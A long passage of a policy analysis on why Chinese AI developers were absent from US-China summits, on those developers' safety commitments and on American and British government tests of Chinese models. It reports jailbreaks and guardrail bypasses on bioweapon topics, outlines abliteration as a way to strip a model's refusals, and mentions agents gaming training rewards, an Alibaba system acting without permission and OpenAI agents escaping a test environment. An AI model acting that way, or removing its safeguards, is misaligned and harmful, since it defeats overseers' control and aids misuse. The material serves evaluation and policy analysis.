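The South China Morning Post gave a shorter but consistent list of expected companies: BYD, CATL and Xiaomi. CNA also mentions Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts that carry data between the chips in AI data centres.

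None of these nine companies is a leading AI developer, and only Xiaomi trains its own large language models. Xiaomi, Hisense and Wanxiang had all sent guests to the May banquet. ByteDance had too, but it is not among the reported candidates for September.

The lists may be incomplete. Chen's remark about visas suggests that Beijing had considered AI companies, though he named none. Neither newspaper named the executives who reached Washington. One of the South China Morning Post's sources expected the group to include people from electric-car companies, which were especially keen to invest in the United States. There is no evidence that anyone from the seven leading developers made the trip.

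If Washington had sent the invitations, the Chinese guests would probably have come from companies that make cars, batteries and appliances. A successful business delegation would have balanced the guest list at the White House without including any engineers from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

### Shenzhen in November

Before the Washington dinner was over, some observers were looking to Shenzhen as a better occasion for business. Zhang Yun, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that Xi's three days in Washington had been too short and too political for business. He pointed out that Shenzhen is a centre of China's technology industry.

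It isn't clear whether any AI developer took part when Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. There does not seem to be a public guest list like the one from the White House. Huang, who had attended both earlier events, was not running Nvidia that week because he had resigned and had not yet been reinstated.

Sightings of executives in Shenzhen would also not prove that they attended the summit between the two presidents. The APEC summit has its own programme for business leaders, who can attend it without meeting the presidents. Tencent's managers were in the city anyway because the company has its headquarters there.

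## What do leading Chinese developers do about safety?

The leading Chinese developers have signed safety promises, and most employ safety researchers. But Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the three graded in July in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), had not published plans for handling severe risks. In American government tests, Chinese models' safeguards have mostly been weaker than those of American models.

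### Promises since 2024

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. In 2025, Elmgren found that none of the Chinese signatories had done what they promised, though compliance was uneven among the other signatories too.

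In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. The China AI Safety and Development Association reissued these in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign the second time, and its reasons are not public. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to AI Safety in China.

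All of these promises are voluntary, so the best evidence of whether a company takes them seriously is what it has published since.

### What the companies have published

By late 2025, at least 12 companies worldwide had published frontier safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and France's Mistral did not. The institute did not grade Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent.

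A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's decisions with its own rules, but the company can still change those rules. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. American and Chinese companies therefore differ more in what they have published than in what they are bound to do.

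Chinese developers publish safety research. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) lists a paper by Tencent and Tsinghua University on risks that arise during training, and one by ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that tests models on scientific subjects. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba discloses its models' tendency to misbehave more openly than its Chinese peers do. The institute's reviewers also credited Alibaba with properly handling an incident in which one of its systems acted without permission.

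In September and October, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their training rewards, and Moonshot's curbs on the use of Kimi for hacking.

White found safety staff at most of the big laboratories in April, but they mainly worked on content moderation, legal compliance and misuse. White found little of the discussion of existential risk that is common at Anthropic or OpenAI. Visitors to the World AI Conference in July had a similar impression. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a separate research priority.

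Several people told the Asia Society's visitors that American chip controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power for safety tests. This is plausible for large batches of agent tests, which can run for hours. But testing a model takes far less computing power than training it, and writing a safety framework takes almost none.

### The Shanghai framework and the state's testers

The most detailed Chinese plan for severe AI risks comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not one of the seven leading developers. It published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework analyses each danger by where people use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. For a biological weapon, these might be a freely downloadable model, a malicious person with some laboratory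 training, and the model's skill at fixing failed experiments.

The framework sets two thresholds. The "yellow line" is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a more restricted release. The "red line" marks an intolerable danger, at which the developer should suspend development or release. The laboratory's general principle is that safety and capability should rise at the same rate. It calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal line the two would trace on a graph.

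The laboratory and Concordia AI also tested models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research without human control
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

In the first round, in 2025, no model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also proposes ways to reduce the risks.

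DeepSeek and Moonshot are not obliged to follow any of this, but the framework's ideas could still reach them through national standards. Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory, has also chaired the AI safety working group at TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, since March. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. Concordia AI is a member of the group.

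Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association during the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The association deals with foreign safety institutes but doesn't appear to test models itself. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports.

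The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, invites companies to register for its safety tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Its tests of coding models found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, AI Safety in China reported. But CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, so foreign governments can't tell which company has a problem. It also isn't clear when CAICT will publish results for the frontier risks it added to its list in February, such as deception and loss of control.

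### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. The experts used evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a company survey. Each expert graded only the subjects they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. The highest possible overall score was 4.3.

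| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | D- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
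| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- |

The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, where reviewers found little or nothing to grade. Zhipu and Alibaba did better on current harms than Meta and xAI, partly because that category counts incidents such as xAI's Grok producing sexual images of minors. Both also finished ahead of xAI overall, so the Chinese companies did not all rank below the American ones.

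The index can't distinguish a company that does nothing on safety from one that does good work but doesn't disclose it, as the institute acknowledges. Of the three Chinese companies, only Zhipu answered the survey.

Some indicators also favour Western companies. These indicators include reporting to the G7, signing a European Union code of practice, and endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. To reduce this bias, the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation and included Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing AI safety institute, on the panel. But it concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the rules they operate under rather than their own leadership on safety. One reviewer described deferring entirely to the government on existential risk as "complete passivity".

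### American and British tests of Chinese models

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, measures the models directly, so its results depend less on what companies disclose. The table shows some results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 |
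| Hacking challenges (CTF Archive) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| School mathematics competition (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 |

The Chinese models scored close to the American ones on exam questions but far below them on PortBench. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private, so no developer can have trained on them. Exam scores may be inflated because the questions circulate widely online. The gap may also be larger on PortBench because its tasks require much longer work than exam questions.

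Results from AISI, the UK's testing institute, support the second explanation. The gap was wider when models had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network than on narrow cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the findings are AISI's.

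#### Safeguards

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse dangerous requests. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking questions, even when testers used publicly known tricks ("jailbreaks") to get around its safeguards. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

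CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, found larger differences. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that its overall capabilities were about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

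#### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, a few days before the company was due to publish the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two experiments.

The first was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's own test. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

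The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models managed six and seven. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

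Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, later said it had got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm models to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard did not establish whether the models' advice would have worked. Moonshot said it was reviewing the findings, was talking to Mindgard and welcomed outside testing, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.

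#### How fair are the tests?

CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as the public gets them, with their companies' extra filters switched on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu might add to its online service. CAISI acknowledges that testing through Zhipu's service might have given different results. Its results are good evidence of what a criminal could do with the downloaded model, but they reveal little about how carefully Zhipu runs its own product.

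CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricts chip sales to the same companies, and some of CAISI's tests are political. When it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it measured how often the model repeated Communist Party talking points (about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English) and how many people had downloaded it. These measurements may interest buyers but have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. A Chinese developer could reasonably suspect that the evaluations are partly meant to put customers off.

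The capability results are harder to dismiss, since AISI publicly backed the Kimi findings and reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. But they are becoming outdated, because Zhipu has since released GLM-5.3 and Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI has built the first Chinese platform that tracks catastrophic risks across many companies' models. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, compared models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Concordia AI runs the same tests repeatedly because companies' own assessments use different methods and one-off outside tests can't show a trend.

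In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of its platform in July and then reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold.

A higher index could reflect greater abilities as well as weaker safeguards, so it doesn't directly measure a developer's carelessness. Concordia AI also helped write the Shanghai framework and sits on the national standards group, so it isn't a complete outsider. But Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a warning from Concordia AI than one from an American government office.

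### What open weights do to a promise

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that once a company publishes its model's weights, people can change the model and run it outside the company's app, so the company can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or add filters.

Users who download a model can remove any refusals its developer trained into it. In one common method, called abliteration, the user compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find the pattern that accompanies a refusal, then edits the weights so that this pattern can no longer form. The model keeps most of its skills but stops refusing. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals intact, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

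An open-weight developer therefore has to do its most important safety work before release. It can test the model, remove dangerous material from the training data, or decide not to publish the weights. The Seoul promise not to release a model that is too dangerous would still be meaningful, but a company that misjudged the danger could not recall the weights.

Zhipu was right to delay GLM-5.3's weights for safety work, but the delay did not stop Lee of Epoch AI from using the model to build the Firefox attacks. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the British and American test, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. There is no sign that either government had asked Moonshot to withhold them. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, and the decision to publish weights would be harder for a future model at the frontier.

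Open weights also help with safety by making models easier for outsiders to test. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 thoroughly without permission from Zhipu or Beijing, while testers usually need a company's cooperation to examine a closed model with its filters off. Open weights would also make it much easier for the two governments to check each other's claims about a model, if they ever wanted to.

Chinese officials and scholars have noticed the risk. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an official standards roadmap that showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Two legal scholars at Tongji University want a permanent centre to assess open-source models, with stricter treatment for those that would be most dangerous if misused. According to AI Safety in China, they don't think regulation is urgent yet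 but say a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

Beijing has so far let the releases continue. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and notes that open models have spread Chinese technology and goodwill around the world. Xi spoke in favour of open source in July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. However, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary.

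### What the founders say

Heads of Chinese AI companies say much less in public about extreme risks than Dario Amodei or Sam Altman do. The clearest exception is Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, who signed a statement on red lines for AI after a meeting of scientists in Beijing in March 2024.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public and does not appear to have said anything about loss of control. The closest thing to a warning from his company came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher, at the World Internet Conference in November 2025. Reuters reported that Chen was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because it could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years.

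Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Tencent's Pony Ma included "controllable" in a list of general principles for AI in 2018. Public warnings about loss of control are hard to find from Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Yan Junjie of MiniMax or Liang Rubo of ByteDance.

### Meetings away from the summits

Chinese scientists attend international meetings on AI safety much more often than Chinese companies do. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Regular participants include the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the prominent Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

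The statement that Zhang Peng signed came from the second meeting. It says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or deceive its makers. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted these limits. Later meetings took place in Venice and Shanghai.

The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere held private talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times reported. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions. ByteDance and Tencent did not take part.

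The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run talks on AI and international security since 2019, mostly between academics and former officials. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms, which is modest but useful for governments that have not yet defined an AI incident. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre involved, called in May for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The idea may have reached officials through these talks, though Bessent credits the US government with it.

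More recent meetings have also focused on emergencies. During the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Concordia AI, Tsinghua, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups held a workshop on preparing for crises caused by advanced AI.

The scientists' work has a more direct route to government in Singapore, whose AI safety institute published the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The report's steering committee includes Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, as well as Bengio, Russell and a Singaporean official. Another member, Chris Meserole, runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American developers. The report covers practical subjects, such as how to test a system before release and how to make sure people can interrupt it.

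Companies also take part in the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Moonshot had a stand for Kimi K3 in July. Foreign speakers at Concordia AI's safety forum included Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to President Biden. When the Asia Society's visitors asked people at the conference what goodwill gesture they wanted from Washington, the most common request was to remove companies from US trade blacklists.

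## What does the absence of Chinese developers from the summits show?

The absence of Chinese developers from the summits is very weak evidence of how seriously Beijing or the companies take AI safety. Washington controlled the invitations to the White House dinner in September, and no Chinese company had a guest there. Beijing chose the Chinese guests for its own banquet in May, but it mostly picked companies that do business with American ones. A government that cared about AI safety had no special reason to send developers to either event.

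### What a guest list can reveal

A guest list is decent evidence of a government's priorities if that government drew it up and it can be compared with an earlier list. The Japan Times (2025) compared the entrepreneurs Xi met in Beijing in February 2025 with those at a similar meeting in 2018. The executives in the front row in 2018 came from industries ranging from technology to energy, and few were famous. The 2025 group included the founders of Huawei, BYD, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. The newspaper linked the change to China's technology war with the United States, which is a reasonable inference because Beijing controlled both lists.

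Beijing did not control the guest list for the September dinner, but it chose the officials who travelled with Xi. None of those officials who attended the dinner came from the bodies with the most expertise in Chinese AI models, which suggests that Beijing did not plan detailed technical talks on AI in Washington that week. However, the two governments had already discussed AI in New York four days earlier, perhaps with different people present.

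A guest list is even weaker evidence of what a company thinks, because DeepSeek could not have attended the White House dinner without an invitation, and some of its staff reportedly need official permission to travel abroad.

### Why were Chinese executives missing?

Most of the proposed explanations are about Chinese business in general. We can compare them more easily by asking what else should have happened if each were true.

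The South China Morning Post's sources mainly blamed a dispute over reciprocity. If they are right, we would expect Beijing to have asked for places and Washington to have stalled or refused. Reuters' sources describe much the same thing. Beijing proposed a roundtable of American and Chinese chief executives, but the White House rejected it, according to The Standard's *BYD, CATL, Xiaomi executives may join Xi's US visit, sources say*. Another version of the Reuters reporting, Bonik Barta's *China's Xi seeks to bring large CEO delegation on US visit*, quotes an American official who said, without explaining what that meant, that the White House "is not tracking a Chinese CEO delegation".

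Just before Xi arrived, one source told Reuters that the White House had other priorities, and another said that American officials did not want companies they believed had links to China's military (The Korea Times, *China's Xi to visit Washington without CEO delegation, sources say*, 2026). No Chinese company got a seat at the September dinner, so military links can't be the whole explanation unless officials suspected every candidate. But both sources attributed the decision to Washington, so the dinner is better evidence of American preferences than of Chinese ones.

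Visa trouble may have stopped some people, but it looks like a minor cause. George Chen of The Asia Group blamed visas and internal bureaucracy for the absence. If visas were to blame, we would expect late or refused applications. But one of Reuters' sources had expected the State Department to approve the delegation's visas, and several executives did reach Washington.

Xi's government spent weeks organising a delegation of executives, and its commerce ministry contacted companies. This suggests that Xi was interested in bringing them, even though Steve Tsang of the SOAS China Institute thought that politics and appearances mattered more to him than business deals. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi to bring large CEO delegation on US visit, sources say*, the aims included showing that China supported investment in the United States and offering the White House some economic successes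 before the midterm elections.

Tsang's explanation fits what happened next, since Beijing dropped the matter when it threatened to spoil the visit. But concern for appearances could also have been a reason to send the executives. One of the South China Morning Post's sources said attending in numbers would have been "a huge soft power coup".

Chen also offered a broader explanation in The Straits Times' *Chinese brands are scarce on Washington's streets, so are the CEOs*. He said a matching group of executives was "nice to have, but not necessary" for Xi, because the Chinese system is always about the Party and its ruler. Consistent with this, Reuters reports that Xi rarely takes executives abroad. Their absence is therefore normal, whatever the summit is about, though Chen's explanation doesn't account for why Beijing tried to bring such a group in September.

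#### Was Beijing hiding its best companies?

The Wire China argues that Beijing, as host of the May banquet, wanted to project stability and so avoided drawing attention to its most competitive and controversial companies in electric cars, chips and AI. Most of the guests fit this account, including five who ran manufacturers with established places in American supply chains. ByteDance was the most controversial company there, but it had settled its dispute with the Trump administration over TikTok.

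Beijing did not keep the same companies out of sight later in the year, which suggests that this was not a lasting policy. BYD and the battery maker CATL were among the candidates for September, although both were on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links. One of Reuters' sources said that Xi planned to bring companies facing American sanctions or other regulatory pressure, just as Trump had brought companies under scrutiny in China.

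In November, a Chinese trade body organised the APEC CEO summit in Shenzhen. The summit's agenda included the heads of BYD, CATL, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree, according to *China's tech bosses and Musk head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit* (Stan, 2026). None of them had attended the May banquet.

Beijing could still be keeping its leading AI developers in particular away from Trump. None of the seven is among the speakers Stan names, and only ByteDance was at the banquet. By May, Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its models, so inviting their founders could have been awkward. But the same pattern would appear if Beijing simply picked guests who had deals to discuss with Boeing, Apple or Tesla.

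#### Did the companies have anything to gain?

The analyst Dan Wang argues that Chinese companies had little to gain from the Washington trip, given the hostility in Congress and China's drive for self-reliance. But a few executives travelled without invitations, and electric-car companies were reportedly keen to invest in the United States, so some companies seem to have disagreed.

The argument is more convincing for AI developers. A month after the dinner, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their computer systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). A dinner would probably not have prevented that order. There is no report of a leading AI developer asking or refusing to join the trip, so Wang's explanation remains untested for them.

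### When would an absence be informative?

The developers' absence should change our view of Beijing only if they would have been more likely to attend had Beijing cared about AI safety. Bayes' rule expresses this in numbers. We start with the odds that a claim is true and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what we saw if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

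No leading AI developer was among the reported candidates for Xi's September delegation, but this is very weak evidence that Beijing treats AI safety as a low priority. We assume that a Beijing with little interest in safety would leave developers out 95% of the time. A Beijing that cared might still leave them out 85% of the time, because the delegation was meant to promote investment. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.12, which would raise the probability that Beijing treats safety as a low priority from 50% to only about 53%.

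Other assumptions give other results. All the numbers in this table are illustrative, and each row starts from 50%.

| Observation | Probability if safety is a low priority | Probability if safety is a high priority | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability that it is a low priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No developers at the dinner, once we know that no Chinese company had an invitation | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
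| No developers among the candidates, for a delegation about investment | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| The same, if a government that cared would usually have included developers | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| Beijing refuses to send engineers to a technical session it had agreed to (hypothetical) | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |

The 85% looks much closer to the truth than the 20% in the third row, and the absence is damning only if the true figure is near 20%. In May, Bessent was publicly describing plans for AI talks with China, yet Trump's delegation to Beijing included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. China agreed to the dialogue that same month, though only one leading developer attended its banquet. Both governments were therefore willing to pursue AI talks without bringing most of their main developers.

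The absences in May and September are also not independent pieces of evidence. If Xi generally gives executives a minor role, developers would be less likely to appear at either summit, so the second absence would add little to the first.

### Why did American executives come?

The presence of American executives is equally weak evidence that they care about safety. Those who went to Beijing in May hoped the summit would create enough goodwill to win them regulatory approvals, access to the Chinese market and investment opportunities, according to Reuters' sources in Inside Retail. Zhang's *Top Chinese, US Execs Meet at State Dinner as Trump Visits China* reports that several executives spoke to Xinhua during the visit about China's market, supply chains and economic growth.

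Chinese developers might not have had much to do at the summits even if they had attended. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the American group had been put together at short notice and that its members were "more wallflowers than serious participants".

In September the executives were there partly for show. Chen said gathering them let Trump show off American competitiveness, particularly in AI. An executive with no interest in safety would have had as much reason to accept a seat near two presidents as one who worried about it.

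Attendance is also a poor indicator of the companies' safety records. Anthropic had the highest score in the Future of Life Institute's index but attended neither event. Elon Musk attended both, although xAI, which developed his Grok models, scored lower than Zhipu and Alibaba.

In November, Trump took no official business delegation to Shenzhen. Musk was the main executive who travelled with him, and others attended the APEC events at China's invitation, according to Reuters reporting in 24h's *Tỷ phú Jensen Huang vắng bóng tại APEC* (2026). Google, whose chief executive had been at the White House dinner, sent its head of government affairs. This lower attendance is weak evidence that American developers had become less worried about AI in the two months since the dinner.

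The executives attended a dinner, not the AI talks in New York, where no company from either country is known to have taken part. OpenAI's public call that week for secure channels between governments is much better evidence of its views than Sam Altman's attendance at the dinner.

### Do the AI talks need the companies?

Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official, said the executives' absence made little difference to the negotiations but did have a downside, according to CNA's *What corporate China's absence from Trump-Xi state banquet says* (2026). For AI, any serious downside would come from leaving developers out of the dialogue itself.

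China's commerce ministry confirmed that the New York talks were the first round of that dialogue and said follow-up work would also go through the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade officials can arrange a meeting and agree on wording, but they need someone else to tell them whether a proposed safety measure would work.

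Government testers could supply much of that knowledge. The United States has CAISI, and China could draw on CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They can examine any open-weight model without the developer's help, but they can't see an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. They may also never hear about an accident inside a company. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, for example, the company's engineers were best placed to explain what the agents had been told to do and which barriers had failed.

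Developers could also warn officials about promises that companies can't keep. Suppose the two governments agreed that developers would fix any dangerous flaw found after a model's release. ByteDance could do this for its closed models, but Moonshot could not fix the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded. A trade negotiator might miss this problem, which an engineer would notice immediately.

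#### The case for keeping companies out

Companies have a conflict of interest in talks about rules that would bind them. Moonshot would benefit from a definition of "frontier model" that excluded Kimi, and OpenAI would benefit from tests that its cheaper rivals couldn't afford. A developer that took part would also learn early about rules its competitors might soon have to follow. If only the largest companies took part, smaller ones would have good reason to distrust the result.

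Chinese and American developers are also accusing one another of misconduct. If Anthropic and Moonshot both attended, a session on testing could easily become an argument about copied models. Chinese companies would probably raise American blacklists too, since the most common request the Asia Society's visitors heard in Shanghai was about them. A Chinese executive sitting beside government officials would be unlikely to admit a safety problem that the government had not already acknowledged.

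Governments may also hesitate to expose their engineers to the other side. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value the dialogue partly because it could give Washington insight into China's AI advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The chance of such insight is as good a reason for Beijing to keep its engineers at home as it is for Washington to want them there.

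The best arrangement is probably to consult developers without letting them negotiate. Each government could privately ask its own companies whether a draft commitment was practical. The two delegations could then invite engineers to a technical session on a narrow subject, such as how to test whether a model can attack a power grid, and have them leave before discussing commitments. The companies would still have influence through lobbying at home, but people who don't work for them would make the decisions.

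The roundtable that Beijing proposed for September would not have been a good substitute, because few of the candidates for Xi's delegation had much to do with AI.

### Better evidence than a guest list

Decisions that require a government or a company to give something up are usually more informative, because someone who didn't care would be less likely to make them. In May, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society proposed such a test for China's chip policy in DigiChina's forum, writing that deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips, and what companies used them for, would show whether security hawks or supporters of faster development were gaining ground in Beijing. China has since refused most of the deliveries, which suggests that the hawks have more influence. This is evidence about dependence on American chips rather than AI safety, but the same approach would work for safety.

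Lee also argued that Beijing has a selfish reason to want an agreement on AI misuse. It fears that American companies will build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remain exposed. If Lee is right, Chinese negotiators should keep asking about cyber risks in the dialogue, even when no Chinese executive attends the summit.

It will be a good sign if the next Chinese delegation includes people who test models, or if Beijing lets engineers from DeepSeek or Alibaba travel to a technical meeting despite its exit controls. Stopping a popular open-weight release on safety grounds would be a much stronger sign, because Beijing would be giving up some of the commercial and diplomatic benefits of Chinese AI. Washington could face a similar test if CAISI found a serious danger in an American model shortly before its launch.

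The most useful evidence about the companies would be a published safety framework, access for outside testers before release, and a willingness to delay a model that fails testing. Zhipu has already delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work. It lost some time in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks, but a company can also cite safety when a delay has other causes. Zhipu could make its explanation more convincing by publishing what its testers found and what it changed before the release.

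## How could an AI incident channel work?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have published no rules for doing so. The American fact sheet and the list of results published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs each give the channel one sentence, and by 6 December neither government had announced that it was open. They still have to settle:

- which incidents count
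- who sends and receives the warnings
- how fast a warning must go out
- what it must disclose
- whether developers have to report to their own government first
- what a government should do when it receives a warning

Bessent told CNBC on 21 September that officials would discuss such "protocols" in Shenzhen about two months later, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Neither government has published any protocols since.

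### Which incidents count?

In the same interview, Bessent gave "uncontrollable agents" and cyberattacks by non-state groups as examples of dangers the two governments might agree on. A day earlier he had proposed warnings about incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). By November he was talking about serious incidents involving each country's own models.

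The November version has a gap. If a gang in a third country attacked an American power company with a downloaded copy of Kimi, the model would be Chinese, but Moonshot could not know how the gang was using it. The US government would find out first. It would make more sense to expect a warning from whichever government discovers the incident, no matter who made the model. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which draws on Reuters, describes something closer to this, with warnings about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world.

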